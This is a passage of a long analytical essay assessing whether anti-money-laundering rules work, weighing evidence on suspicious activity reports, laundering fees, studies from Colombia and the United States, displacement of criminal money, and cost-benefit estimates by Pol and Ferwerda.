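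Anthony's number is therefore only slightly too low, but his comparison is misleading. He compares reports from the whole country, on every kind of crime, with one agency's new cases, even though 464 agencies can search the database. In almost every federal court district, teams of investigators from several agencies meet regularly to read SARs and pass leads to whichever agency should handle them. A SAR about the car wash might lead to a drug investigation that never appears in the IRS's count. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to Bramwell. This is one of the few seizure figures for investigators who start from the reports.

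FinCEN's figures for the FBI are much vaguer. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025. The share of its active investigations linked to a report ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for drug trafficking by organised crime. FinCEN doesn't say how many of these investigations began with a report. Anthony suspects that the number is embarrassing, but the FBI may not know it. GAO found that few agencies track the results of using CTRs, and that some had trouble deciding what counts as "using" a report.

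Anthony also divides the 5,957 arrests by 28.7 million reports and calls the result, 0.02%, an effective success rate. This treats each arrest as the result of a single report. In the 37 cases that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 440 per case. Those cases probably relied on reports more than most, but they show why the number of reports per arrest is a poor measure of whether the reports were useful.

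It is fairer to consider SARs and CTRs separately. The IRS opened one case for about every 18,000 SARs filed and one for about every 780,000 CTRs. Including other agencies' cases would raise both rates and might narrow the gap between them, but the gap is so large that CTRs are very unlikely to be nearly as good a source of new cases as SARs.

### Could investigators use warrants instead?

FinCEN and the IRS respond to this kind of criticism by saying that the reports support investigations already under way. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 92% said the data had supported an existing investigation or examination, and 86% said it had helped them open a new one. FinCEN admits that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO has found these surveys unreliable. The 86% and the IRS's 11.7% can both be true, although Anthony thinks they contradict each other. An investigator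 who has opened one case from a report and ten from informants would count toward the 86%.

In his more serious argument, Anthony accepts that reports help with existing cases. But if they are useful mainly once the police suspect somebody, he says, the police could get the same information from the bank with a warrant, and nobody would have to report millions of innocent people. He also repeats an account from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who was delighted to learn that the FBI used FinCEN's data. When Fox asked what for, he was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

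GAO's survey gives this argument some support. About 91% of agencies said they could have used bank records in place of CTRs, 51% with similar efficiency and 40% less efficiently. No comparable figures exist for SARs, which, unlike ordinary bank records, explain why the bank was suspicious.

But an investigator can't ask a bank for records without knowing which bank to ask. If the owner of the car wash has accounts at three banks and the police know of one, a search of the reports may reveal the other two. About three quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey said it was very important that CTRs gave them account information they couldn't find elsewhere. A CTR can also identify the person who brought in the cash for a business, which IRS officials told GAO that bank records may not do.

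The list of suspects that FinCEN regularly sends to banks could fill part of this gap. In fiscal 2025, agencies used it to ask about 6,883 people and businesses and got 64,259 positive responses, about nine per name. Agencies can use it without any earlier report on the suspect, but only for suspected terrorism or money laundering. Two thirds of agencies said it could have replaced CTRs, but only a quarter said it would have been similarly efficient.

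Timing is also a problem, because investigators often search the reports to decide whether a tip is worth pursuing, before they have the probable cause that a warrant requires. Anthony thinks the Constitution should prevent these early searches, while investigators see them as much of the database's value. No agency has published a count of the cases that investigators would have lost or abandoned without the reports. Such a count couldn't settle this disagreement, but it could show how much a warrant requirement would hinder investigations.

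Anthony's case is strongest for CTRs, which start very few investigations and which most agencies could replace. It is weaker for SARs. Without them, the IRS alone would lose about 270 new cases a year, unless it found those suspects some other way. Other agencies would lose an unknown number.

FinCEN's results are clearer when a victim reports the crime. Its Rapid Response Program works with foreign FIUs to stop stolen money before the thieves move it on. In fiscal 2025, the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses, mostly from online fraud. Its partners froze half of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million during the year. Because these cases start with someone who knows a crime has happened, they are evidence for quick cooperation between FIUs, but not for asking banks to guess which customers are criminals.

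### What regulators are changing

American regulators have begun to reduce some of the pressure on banks to file. In answers published in October 2025, they confirmed that a bank needn't file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. A bank also needn't routinely review a customer again after every SAR. The florist who happens to deposit $9,000 is therefore less likely to be reported than before, if nothing else suggests she is avoiding a CTR. Fiscal 2025 had already ended, so any effect on the number of SARs would first appear in the figures for fiscal 2026.

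The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 could matter more, because it covers firms' required AML programmes, including their monitoring. It was still a proposal in late October, so banks must still follow the existing requirements. If the rule led to lighter supervision, the effect would be like that of a smaller fine in Takáts's model, because a bank would be less likely to pay one. If American banks are filing reports mainly to protect themselves, this should improve the reports. If they are more like the Italian banks, they will file fewer useful reports as well as fewer useless ones.

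Supervisors also can't judge a bank by the usefulness of its reports unless they know which reports were useful. The IRS started a programme in March 2025 to give banks feedback on their filings, but most agencies have little to pass on. Only about 13% of the agencies in GAO's survey tracked their use of CTRs. Of the 23 that described their tracking, two recorded anything about outcomes.

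## Whether the rules deter crime or only move it

Professional launderers charge 5–20% of the money they handle, according to Europol, a far larger share than the authorities seize. The rules may therefore make crime less profitable even though they lead to few seizures. But criminals would pay some of that fee without the rules, and nobody knows how much. A study of Colombian banks suggests that strict rules can drive out drug money. No study has shown convincingly that the rules reduce drug dealing or any other crime that produces the money.

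### The fee as a tax

In his 2023 Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds*, J. P. Koning argues that the rules deter crime. He calls the extra cost of hiding money the "AML tax". His example comes from a study of six Dutch police investigations between 2003 and 2011. The police had arrested people who organised cash shipments to Colombia for drug traffickers and found their bookkeeping, which ranged from rough notes to detailed spreadsheets.

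The traffickers hired brokers to move the money. Couriers flew to Colombia with about €300,000 each, hidden in specially built suitcase compartments. Changing small notes into €500 notes cost 3% of the money moved, a courier cost 2–3% and the plane ticket 0.5%. The brokers also had to pay coordinators, cover the loss when customs caught a courier, and make a profit. The total came to 10–15%, and 17% in the most expensive case. Koning compares this with a bank transfer, which would cost about 0.5%, and treats the difference as a tax that the rules impose on traffickers.

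Suppose a trafficker takes in €100 and pays a 10% laundering fee, or €10. If the authorities recover 2% of criminal proceeds, he loses another €2 on average. A critic who looks only at the recovery rate will miss the fee, which costs the trafficker five times as much as seizures do.

The couriers' 15% fee doesn't support Koning's claim that, without the rules, traffickers' profits would be 15% higher or, if they passed on the savings, cocaine would be about 15% cheaper. If a trafficker has €50 of other costs for every €100 of sales, the fee cuts his profit from €50 to €35, so abolishing it would raise his profit by 43%. The price of cocaine would probably fall by less than 15%, because the couriers carried traffickers' money and not everything that users had paid. If users pay €100 for cocaine that the importer sold for €30, a 15% fee on the importer's share is only €4.50. Dealers further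 down the chain may pay fees too, but many spend most of what they earn and so have little to launder.

How much the fee deters an offender depends on how profitable the crime is. A €10 fee takes an eighth of the profit of someone who would otherwise keep €80 out of every €100, but most of the profit of someone who would keep €12. If the rules act as a tax, they should drive people out of low-margin crimes long before they deter cocaine importers.

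### How much of the fee is due to the rules

Europol says launderers' fees vary with where the money comes from and where it is going. Besides hiding the money's criminal origin, launderers collect cash in one country and deliver its value in another, in whatever form the customer wants, and some brokers guarantee the transfer. An importer has to pay his suppliers abroad whatever the banking rules are, so part of the fee is the price of moving money.

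A criminal would have reasons to avoid banks even if they had no duty to report him. The police could still demand his records once they suspected him, and laundering would still be a crime. Some of what he pays to stay out of the bank is therefore due to ordinary policing rather than to the rules that make banks police their customers.

But traffickers do use official channels when nobody asks questions. From 1977 to 1991, Colombia's central bank ran an office where exporters could exchange foreign currency. The office had no controls, and drug dealers used it too, according to *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a working paper by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams on Colombia's later rules. This supports Koning's view that at least some traffickers would choose a cheap bank transfer if they could.

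Europol reports that about 30% of the criminal networks in the EU use professional launderers or underground bankers, while almost 70% use basic techniques. Laundering without a professional still costs money. For example, a criminal who launders cash through his own car wash has to pay tax on sales he never made. Criminals also launder only part of what they earn, which UNODC assumes is about 70%.

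The table shows how much these points matter if the authorities seize €2 of every €100. The 3% that criminals would pay without the rules is an invented figure.

| Assumptions | Cost due to the rules, per €100 of proceeds | Compared with seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fee on all €100, no fee without the rules | €10.00 | 5 times as much |
| 10% fee on €70, no fee without the rules | €7.00 | 3.5 times as much |
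| 10% fee on €70, 3% fee without the rules | €4.90 | 2.5 times as much |
| 5% fee on €70, 3% fee without the rules | €1.40 | 0.7 times as much |
| 20% fee on €70, 3% fee without the rules | €11.90 | 6 times as much |

Under most of these assumptions, the fee costs criminals more than seizures do, but "five times" is only one possible estimate. The comparison also leaves out prison, which may worry a trafficker more than either.

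In one Europol case, a Spanish network of cash collectors working for a broker in Dubai laundered over €200 million. At fees of 5–20%, its customers would have paid between €10 million and €40 million. When the police arrested six suspects in September 2022, they seized €500,000 in cash, two properties, seven vehicles and several bank accounts. Unless the properties and accounts were very valuable, the customers had paid much more in fees than the police seized.

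The Dutch evidence has a selection problem because it comes from six brokers whom the police found and who smuggled banknotes. It can't show how many other traffickers used a cheaper method. One of Koning's readers pointed out that the Dutch study called its explanation for the choice of such an expensive method "highly speculative and incomplete". Koning replied that the rules don't push every drug transaction out of the banks, but that the ones they do push out should count as successes.

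Although the fees go to other criminals, criminals as a group still lose something, because they have to buy plane tickets, spend time as couriers and risk prison. The fees also deter the importer as much as they would if he paid them to someone honest. But the rules create the demand for the broker's services, and his profit is income from crime, whereas an ordinary tax would at least raise money for the state.

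### What a fall in fees would mean

If the rules were becoming more effective, we would expect launderers to charge more, but the available figures don't show whether they do. Launderers in the Dutch cases from 2003–2011 charged 10–15%, well inside the 5–20% range Europol gave in 2023. The two sets of figures also cover different routes and services, so fees on any one route could have doubled or halved without our noticing.

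Chinese laundering networks reportedly charge far less than their competitors. If so, the rules tax their customers much less than Koning's example suggests. With a fee of 2% instead of 10%, the cost of laundering €100 would fall from €10 to €2, the same as the average loss to seizures. Compared with a bank transfer costing 0.5%, the rules would add only €1.50.

Europol says these networks can transfer value between countries without moving cash. A broker takes euros from a dealer in Europe, and a partner abroad pays out the same value. The two later settle up through trade in goods, and trade between the EU and China is so large that the payments are easy to hide in it.

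A broker can also charge the dealer very little if somebody else wants the dealer's cash. China limits how much money its residents can take abroad, so some of them will pay extra for euros or dollars that are already outside the country. Suppose a broker needs to earn 10% on each transaction. If a buyer in China pays him an 8% premium for the dealer's euros, he can charge the dealer only 2%. The low fee would then result from China's currency controls and wouldn't show that European banks had become careless.

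Fees could also fall because more launderers are competing, new technology has made the work cheaper, or banks have become easier to fool. In each of these cases, crime becomes more profitable and the rules deter less of it. But fees could fall because there is less crime, and therefore less money to launder, which may be a sign that the rules are working.

Economists would normally separate these explanations by looking at quantities as well as prices. If launderers were charging less and handling more money, that would mean their services had become cheaper to provide. If they were charging less and handling less, their customers would probably have less to launder. But estimates of the amount laundered are too poor for this method to help much.

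A low laundering fee wouldn't prove that the rules had no effect, because the fee might be even lower without them. Deterrence depends on the difference between what criminals pay now and what they would pay without the rules, and a falling fee shows only what they pay now.

### Drug money in Colombian banks

If the rules work as intended, banks should hold less criminal money. *Drug money and bank lending* (2026), the published version of the study by Slutzky and his colleagues, suggests that this happened in Colombia. In 2008, the Colombian regulator ordered each bank to develop its own system for managing the risk of laundering. The order had little effect until early 2010, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases.

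Nobody can observe drug money directly, so the researchers measured trafficking by the amount of cocaine police seized in each municipality between 1999 and 2007. They compared how fast bank deposits grew in municipalities with more and less trafficking, before and after the rules.

In the working paper, Slutzky and colleagues find that deposits grew more slowly in municipalities with more exposure to trafficking. A one standard deviation increase in exposure reduced annual growth by 1.2 percentage points, from a normal rate of 9.5%. The 12.4% decrease they report is in the growth rate, not in deposits. Deposits in a municipality with that much additional exposure would still have grown by about 8% a year.

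The slowdown became visible about 18 months after the rules took effect, when laundering cases jumped. This suggests that enforcement mattered more than the rules themselves.

Drug dealers might have responded by moving their money to banks in quieter towns. To test for this, the researchers looked at money that Colombians held abroad, since launderers often send deposits on to foreign accounts. Holdings in places at high risk of laundering, such as Jersey and Switzerland, fell by about 37% relative to holdings elsewhere. They conclude that less money was entering the banks, and that it had not just moved to other parts of Colombia.

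This evidence is less convincing than it looks, because the high-risk group included only five jurisdictions. Foreign governments were also pressing tax havens to give up bank secrecy around the same time, so some Colombians may have taken their money out of Jersey because of the tax authorities. The test also misses money that never passed through a bank, such as the cash that couriers were carrying in from the Netherlands.

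Some of the missing deposits may also have been legally earned. A market trader who is paid in cash may stop using his bank if it starts asking where the cash came from. The researchers couldn't distinguish deposits like his from a drug dealer's.

Even if all the missing money came from drugs, the study shows a drop in laundering through banks, not in crime. According to the working paper, efforts against drug production and trafficking don't seem to have had a discernible impact. Colombia had eight departments without coca in 2008 and only three in a UN survey for 2017. Its potential cocaine output in 2017 was 1,379 tonnes, 31% more than in 2016. These figures give no sign that traffickers were giving up, but they don't prove that the rules failed to deter anyone, because many things besides bank rules affect how much coca farmers grow.

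The rules also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks use deposits from one town to make loans in another, so a bank that loses deposits in a trafficking area has less to lend elsewhere. Slutzky and colleagues compared banks lending within the same municipality, using municipalities with little or no trafficking. Credit grew 9.5 percentage points more slowly at banks that were one standard deviation more dependent on deposits from trafficking areas.

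A one standard deviation increase in a small firm's exposure to the affected banks reduced its sales by 9.3% and its financial debt by 24.3%, relative to similar firms that relied on other banks. Large firms showed no effect, probably because they could borrow elsewhere. Municipalities that depended more on the affected banks also had slower growth in small-firm employment and in the number of firms. The published version also uses satellite data on lights at night, which suggests that the activity had not simply moved into the informal economy.

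These results make it more believable that the banks lost money. If dealers had only switched to another branch of the same bank, that bank would have had no reason to cut its lending. But Colombia had just 16 banks in early 2008, so the comparison depends on a few of them. If some banks that relied on trafficking areas had other problems after the financial crisis, those problems could look like an effect of the rules.

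### Secret buyers of luxury homes

American researchers have studied what happens when the government makes it harder to buy a house in secret. Until 2016, anyone who didn't need a mortgage could buy a mansion through a shell company without telling the authorities who they were. A lender would have had to check who owned the company, but the other firms involved in the sale had no such duty.

In March 2016, FinCEN began requiring title insurance companies to identify the owners of companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The first orders covered purchases above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide*. FinCEN later extended them to 20 more counties and lowered the thresholds. The information went only to law enforcement, but the requirement should still have deterred buyers with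 something to hide from the police.

Two groups of researchers used the same Zillow property data to study the orders and came to opposite conclusions. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, compared purchases shortly before and after the first orders. They estimated that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70%, and found that the prices of expensive homes in the targeted counties grew more slowly.

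Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used 2014–2019 data to compare counties that came under the orders at different times. They found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies. They think the 70% fall probably came from an error in identifying which buyers were companies, and that little evidence of any effect remained after they corrected it.

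If a database stops labelling some buyers with names like "SH LLC" as companies, company purchases will appear to fall even if the same people are buying the same houses. Hundtofte and Rantala had been puzzled that buyers didn't seem to move to counties without orders, and suggested that buyers might have feared secret extensions of the policy. Faulty labels would be a simpler explanation, because a buyer who never stopped buying in Miami would have no reason to go elsewhere.

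The later study is more convincing, partly because Collin and colleagues looked for an effect in many ways. If buyers in Manhattan wanted to avoid identifying themselves, some should have paid $2.99 million instead of $3 million. But they found no cluster of sales just below the thresholds. They did find one when they used the same data to study a New York property tax, so their method could detect such clusters.

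They also found no overall decline in purchases by the companies they thought most likely to be hiding something, such as newly formed companies and those registered in Delaware, Nevada or Wyoming. Buyers also didn't switch to trusts, which the orders didn't cover. Some estimates suggested that the first orders in Miami and Manhattan had an effect, but it disappeared when they compared these purchases with others in the same areas.

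The main weakness is that most people who buy homes through companies may be doing nothing illegal. They might be hiding from creditors, or they might be celebrities who don't want their address in a public record. If one in ten of these purchases involved criminal money, and the orders scared off half of those buyers, total purchases would fall by only 5%. That drop might be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in the housing market.

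Collin and colleagues consider this possibility but think weak enforcement is a better explanation. Title companies may have complied only partly, and nobody had publicly linked a seized property or a criminal investigation to the information the companies collected. The researchers also cite journalists' investigations and an internal FinCEN evaluation indicating that a lot of suspicious money was still reaching the targeted counties.

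This explanation is plausible, and it fits the delay in Colombia, but one of the researchers has an interest in it. David Szakonyi co-founded the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), which campaigns for stricter rules. In *Wide-reaching regulation and tough enforcement critical for protecting U.S real estate*, ACDC welcomed FinCEN's December 2021 proposal to make the orders permanent and nationwide. A finding that the orders failed because nobody enforced them supports the group's case for tougher ones. But his interest doesn't explain why the researchers didn't find an effect, since a campaigner for such orders would presumably have preferred to find that they worked.

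The two studies measure whether secretive buyers avoided one kind of asset, and neither measures crime. Even if purchases had really fallen by 70%, the buyers might have put their money in London flats or paintings instead. Collin and colleagues cite some evidence that property rules can have an effect elsewhere. A study of Singapore found that limits on carrying cash across the border and stricter rules for estate agents lowered the prices of homes bought by people with links to offshore shell companies.

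### Crime rates after the American crackdown

Only one of these studies of particular reforms, *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026), looks at crime rates. It examines what happened after American enforcement became much stricter in late 2012. In November of that year, a regional bank in Delaware lost its charter over laundering failures, and in December HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. About half of enforcement actions in 2002–2011 involved a fine, compared with about 90% in 2012–2015.

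The researchers compared 573 counties that the government had designated as centres of drug trafficking with about 2,600 other counties, from 2010 to 2016. The same rules applied everywhere, but the researchers expected the crackdown to have a larger effect where there was more drug money.

Small banks pulled back from the drug counties and large banks expanded there. The total number of branches didn't change, and total deposits rose by about 2% relative to other counties, the opposite of what happened in Colombia. This doesn't mean that American drug dealers were depositing more, since their deposits may be too small a share of the total for their loss to be noticeable. American banks also had less left to change, because they had been filing reports for decades, while Colombian banks had done little before 2008.

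Total lending to small businesses in the drug counties didn't fall measurably, because large banks replaced the loans that small banks stopped making. The number of businesses there rose by about 1%.

Ağca and colleagues then checked eight categories of crime in FBI data: violent crime, murder, robbery, aggravated assault, property crime, burglary, theft and car theft. Only burglary showed a statistically significant change, a fall of about 4%, and it was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest in common use. At that level, a test gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no real effect, so we would expect about one such result among eight categories by chance.

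This isn't strong evidence that the rules fail to deter crime. The researchers wanted to know whether falling crime could explain the growth in local business, and the FBI figures they used don't cover drug dealing or fraud, which laundering rules ought to affect most. The rules ought to have less effect on a burglar who sells a stolen television for $100, because he doesn't need to launder the money.

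The estimates are also imprecise. Violent crime barely changed, but the margin of error was roughly eight percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate fall. The study compares one group of counties with another, so it also could not detect a reduction in crime that was the same across the whole country.

After the crackdown, the number of restaurants, bars, convenience stores and other businesses that handle a lot of cash fell by about 3% in the drug counties relative to other industries, and their total wages fell by about 7%. The researchers take this as evidence that criminals didn't move money out of the banks to launder it through cash businesses.

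But criminals who own car washes usually use them to get cash into banks. If a bank asks harder questions, the car wash becomes less useful and its owner may close it. The decline could therefore mean that the rules made laundering harder, or that banks had refused accounts to honest restaurants. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the number of restaurants wouldn't show whether more people were carrying cash across the border.

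The drug counties' share of suspicious activity reports also rose, from 74% in 2012 to about 80% in the next two years. Ağca and colleagues suggest that large banks may have been finding more laundering, filing more reports to protect themselves, or doing more business with criminals because they thought they were too big to prosecute. The number of reports is consistent with all three explanations, a problem with report counts in general.

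In *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (2009), Ferwerda compared crime rates in countries with strict and lax rules, but such comparisons are hard to interpret whatever the result. Countries with strict rules are often rich, and their well-funded police could be the reason for any difference in crime. A country may also adopt strict rules because it has a lot of organised crime, which would make the rules look harmful. Police forces differ in which crimes they record, and the shell-company experiment showed that FATF's grades are a poor guide to how well the rules work in practice.

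Researchers could also look for an effect on drug prices. If traffickers pass the cost of laundering on to their customers, cocaine should become more expensive after a crackdown on banks. None of the studies above tested this. In the earlier example, a 15% fee added only 4.5% to what users paid, and a change that small would be hard to detect because so many other things affect the price of cocaine.

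### Where the money goes instead

Europol is sure that displacement happens, and says that stricter rules at ordinary banks have made informal transfer systems such as hawala increasingly attractive to criminals. In hawala, a dealer takes money from a customer in one country and a partner pays it out in another. Europol relies on information from national police forces, which see only the networks they investigate. It gives no figures for how much money moved through these systems before and after the rules changed.

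Cash smuggling is also still common. Police and customs regularly seize large amounts from couriers, and smugglers adapt quickly. When the war in Ukraine restricted air travel, couriers carrying cash to and from Russia switched to cars and trucks.

The evidence on cryptocurrency is mixed. Europol says that crime accounts for less than 1% of cryptocurrency transactions, and that volatile prices and police success in tracing payments seem to deter criminals. But this figure is a share of all cryptocurrency transactions, not of criminal money, so it doesn't show how much money criminals have moved into cryptocurrency. Some services also depend heavily on criminals. Investigators linked about 46% of the assets exchanged through a platform called Bitzlato, worth roughly €1 billion, to criminal activity.

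As the police have become better at tracing cryptocurrency, some criminals have moved a second time, to coins and services that hide who is paying whom. Criminals have also begun to use stablecoins, whose prices are less volatile because they are tied to an ordinary currency.

Launderers can also keep using banks by paying students, migrants and people short of money to pass funds through their accounts. The account is then in the recruit's name, not the criminal's. If the bank reports the customer, the police may find a student who knows very little about the person who paid him.

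The rules can still be useful if they only displace crime, because they push criminals into methods that are more expensive or riskier. If hawala or a suitcase full of banknotes had been cheaper and safer than a bank account, criminals would have used it already. This is the core of Koning's argument. But the added expense and risk can shrink over time. The first trafficker who has to avoid banks must find couriers and people he can trust, while a later one can hire a broker who already has customers, partners and staff in several countries. A study that covers only the first year or two after a crackdown may therefore overstate how much the crackdown deters crime in the long run.

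Displacement can also make investigations harder, because banks have less to report when the rules keep criminals out. A criminal who uses a bank leaves records that the police can search for years, but a broker keeps his own accounts and has reason to hide them. The Dutch police did not find the smugglers' spreadsheets until after the arrests.

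## Attempts to set costs against benefits

Ronald Pol, studying the whole world, and Ferwerda, studying an imaginary EU country, both found that the rules cost around a hundred times as much as the criminal money they recover. The match is a coincidence, because their figures for costs and recoveries are very different. Neither could put a value on preventing crime, which may matter far more than the money recovered. To cover their cost, the rules would have to prevent about 10% of the world's crime for profit on Pol's figures, or about 1% of America's on FinCEN's estimate of American costs.

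### Pol's hundred to one

Pol made his calculation in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). A post on an economics blog, Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), helped to spread it by quoting the main figures. Authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, and firms spend more than $300 billion on compliance:

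$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%

$300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100

The $3 trillion probably comes from UNODC. Pol cites its 2011 study and the World Bank's figure for world GDP in 2017, about $81 trillion. Applying UNODC's 3.6% to that gives $2.9 trillion. If so, his total has all the weaknesses of UNODC's average of older guesses.

The $3 billion is close to UNODC's count of seizures around 2010, which was probably too low. Judge and Kashyap report $7.7 billion in seizures over three years from IRS cases in which the main suspect had a related filing, or about $2.6 billion a year for one American agency. But the same cases produced only $225 million in forfeitures, so the total depends heavily on whether "recovered" means seized or permanently confiscated.

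The $300 billion figure is the weakest of the three. Pol's sources on compliance costs are mainly surveys by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and his total is well above the $213.9 billion that LexisNexis gave for 2020. It also includes checks that banks would make without the law. Pol mentions another $8 billion a year in penalties, which matches a count of fines for 2019, but that year was on course to be a record and may not be typical.

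If the authorities really recover $15 billion and the rules add only $150 billion to firms' costs, the ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Firms would still spend far more than the authorities recover, so Pol's basic point would hold even with large errors in his inputs, although his "hundred" would not. He calls the data "poorly validated" and writes that his "findings cannot be definitive", but thinks the gap between the policy's intended and actual results is huge.

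The main objection to the calculation is that the policy isn't meant to recover money. Pol largely agrees about the purpose. He describes the original goal as using money flows to detect and prevent serious crime, and complains that nobody set a measure for it. He uses the recovery rate instead. *Uncomfortable truths?* (Pol 2018) calls this rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, and an ACC Docket interview with him, *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, also describes it as a useful proxy.

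The recovery rate is a poor proxy for the rules' effect on crime, because it can stay the same even when crime falls sharply. Pol's figures are good evidence that the authorities take very little from criminals, but they can't show that the rules fail to prevent crime. Marginal Revolution concludes that the laws should be scrapped, partly because they also harm privacy and innovation. To justify scrapping the laws on financial grounds alone, we would have to know that the crime prevention they achieve is worth less than $297 billion a year.

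### Ferwerda's imaginary country

Ferwerda wanted to add up every cost and benefit for each of the 27 countries then in the EU, but no country could supply all the figures. He therefore built a model country with 10 million people and American prices. For each item, he took whatever national figures he could find, adjusted them for population and prices, and averaged them.

| Item, per year | Estimate | Based on |
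|---|---|---|
| Duties of banks and other firms | €22.1 million | One Dutch estimate for 2007 |
| Supervision | €14.3 million | Nine countries |
| FIU | €2.9 million | Eleven countries |
| Prison | €2.1 million | Ireland |
| Police and prosecutors | €1.4 million | Hungary |
| Policy making | €0.9 million | Estonia, Ireland and Sweden |
| Courts | €0.4 million | Calculated from the police estimate |
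| **Total cost** | **€44.1 million** | |
| **Confiscations** | **€0.47 million** | Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia |

Ferwerda also lists two costs he could not estimate: the loss of privacy, and the delays and other inefficiencies that the rules cause. Five benefits are also unknown: fines on launderers, less laundering, fewer predicate crimes, less damage to the economy and less risk to the financial sector. Some of these overlap. Less laundering, for example, is valuable mostly because it may lead to less crime, so counting both in full would count the same benefit twice.

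Firms' duties and supervision account for 82% of the total cost, though Ferwerda's text says 84%. Both estimates are shaky. His country estimates for supervision range from €0.3 million to €112.2 million. The highest, for Belgium, is based on the country's gambling regulator, which has a budget of €12 million and a staff of two in his data. The €12 million is probably the regulator's whole budget, since two people could not have spent that much on anti-money-laundering supervision. Ferwerda multiplied it by 11, the number of supervisors in Belgium, because he assumed that all supervisors in a country were the same size. Leaving out Belgium lowers the average for supervision to €2.1 million across the other eight countries, and the total cost to about €32 million.

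The estimate for firms' duties is more likely to be too low. It comes from a letter by the Dutch national auditor, which put the cost in the Netherlands at €40.1 million. The letter cites a budget document for this figure, but Ferwerda's team couldn't find it there. Ferwerda mentions a German study that put the financial sector's costs at €775 million, which would be €93 million in the model country. With that figure, and without Belgium's gambling regulator, the total cost would be about €103 million.

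The confiscation estimate is even more sensitive to Ferwerda's choices. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia each confiscated about €3 million a year in laundering cases. Scaled up to the model country, that averages €17.7 million. But he counted only the share that matched convictions for laundering someone else's money, to correct for assets that a court might have taken anyway. He counted none of the €7.4 million that Cyprus confiscated in 2007, for example. His adjusted figures also stop in 2008, which leaves out Bulgaria's two biggest years.

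In the last step, he seems to have mistakenly added up the years instead of averaging them. His adjusted figures for Bulgaria are €175,000, €207,500 and €11,400 for three successive years, which add up to €393,900. Correcting this sum for Bulgaria's size and prices gives €1,039,896, exactly the top of his range for a single year. He apparently did the same for the other two countries. The average would be about €147,000 a year, less than a third of his estimate.

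The adjustment probably goes too far, because it assumes that the state would have caught every drug dealer who laundered his own money even if no bank had reported him. The right figure is somewhere between €147,000 and €17.7 million. Depending on which figure we choose, the ratio of costs to confiscations ranges from about 2 to 1 to about 700 to 1. Ferwerda's published figures give 93 to 1, which is why he seems to confirm Pol.

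Ferwerda's estimates, scaled up to the whole EU, are €2.2 billion in costs and €23 million in confiscations. Europol's estimate of all confiscations in the EU is about fifty times his confiscations figure. For Germany, he puts costs at €378 million a year, while LexisNexis puts them at $57.1 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Most of his data date from between 2005 and 2012, and the EU has tightened its rules several times since.

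Ferwerda warns that the numbers are only illustrative. He thinks the real question is whether a country is willing to spend almost €44 million, and give up some privacy and efficiency, for unknown benefits.

### How much crime the rules would have to prevent

The rules pay for themselves if

harm prevented > cost of the rules − money recovered

With Pol's inputs, the right-hand side is $297 billion. If every dollar that criminals make does a dollar of harm, the rules must prevent crime worth $297 billion, or 9.9% of the $3 trillion that criminals make today. (That $3 trillion already leaves out any crime the rules prevent. Compared with what criminals would make without the rules, the necessary fall is 9%.)

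The assumption that each dollar of criminal proceeds reflects a dollar of harm is only a convenient starting point, because the ratio varies by crime. Someone who steals $1,000 from a pensioner costs her at least $1,000. A heroin user buys willingly, but the sale may lead to an overdose. A $1 million bribe may persuade a minister to spend $50 million on equipment that nobody needs. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

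| Assumptions | Crime prevented, as a share of today's proceeds |
|---|---|
| Pol's inputs, $1 of harm per dollar | 9.9% |
| $3 of harm per dollar | 3.3% |
| 50 cents of harm per dollar | 19.8% |
| Firms would bear half the cost anyway | 4.9% |
| Firms would bear half the cost anyway, and $3 of harm per dollar | 1.6% |
| Criminals make $2.1 trillion, not $3 trillion | 14.1% |

The result depends much more on the size of the criminal economy than on the amount recovered. Recovering five times as much would lower the first row only from 9.9% to 9.5%. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) repeats a UN range of $800 billion to $2 trillion laundered each year. If we measured harm by the lower figure, the rules would have to prevent crime equal to 37% of that amount.

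Whether the rules are worth their cost in the United States depends on which cost estimate is right. Criminal income, excluding tax evasion, was about 2.3% of American GDP in 2000, and the same share today would be about $700 billion. Ignoring recoveries, the rules would have to prevent crime equal to 1.1% of that $700 billion to break even if they cost $7.5 billion, the top of FinCEN's estimate for 2024, but 8.4% if they cost the $59 billion that critics quote.

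The National Crime Agency estimates that organised crime costs Britain £37 billion a year, so for Britain we can avoid converting criminals' income into harm. British financial firms spend over £26.6 billion on compliance, more than half of what the country spent on defence, according to a press release in Treasury Today for a study produced with Oxford Economics. If that is right, the rules pay for themselves only if organised crime would do at least £64 billion of harm without them, instead of £37 billion. Ferwerda estimates that the rules cost Britain €260 million, in which case they would need to prevent harm equal to only about 0.6% of today's.

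Nobody knows whether the rules meet any of these thresholds. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) still describe a lack of empirical evidence on how well the rules work and what they cost. The study of American crime rates after the 2012 crackdown had a margin of error of about eight percentage points for violent crime. A study that imprecise might detect a 10% fall in crime but would almost certainly miss a 1% fall, which could be enough to justify the cost.

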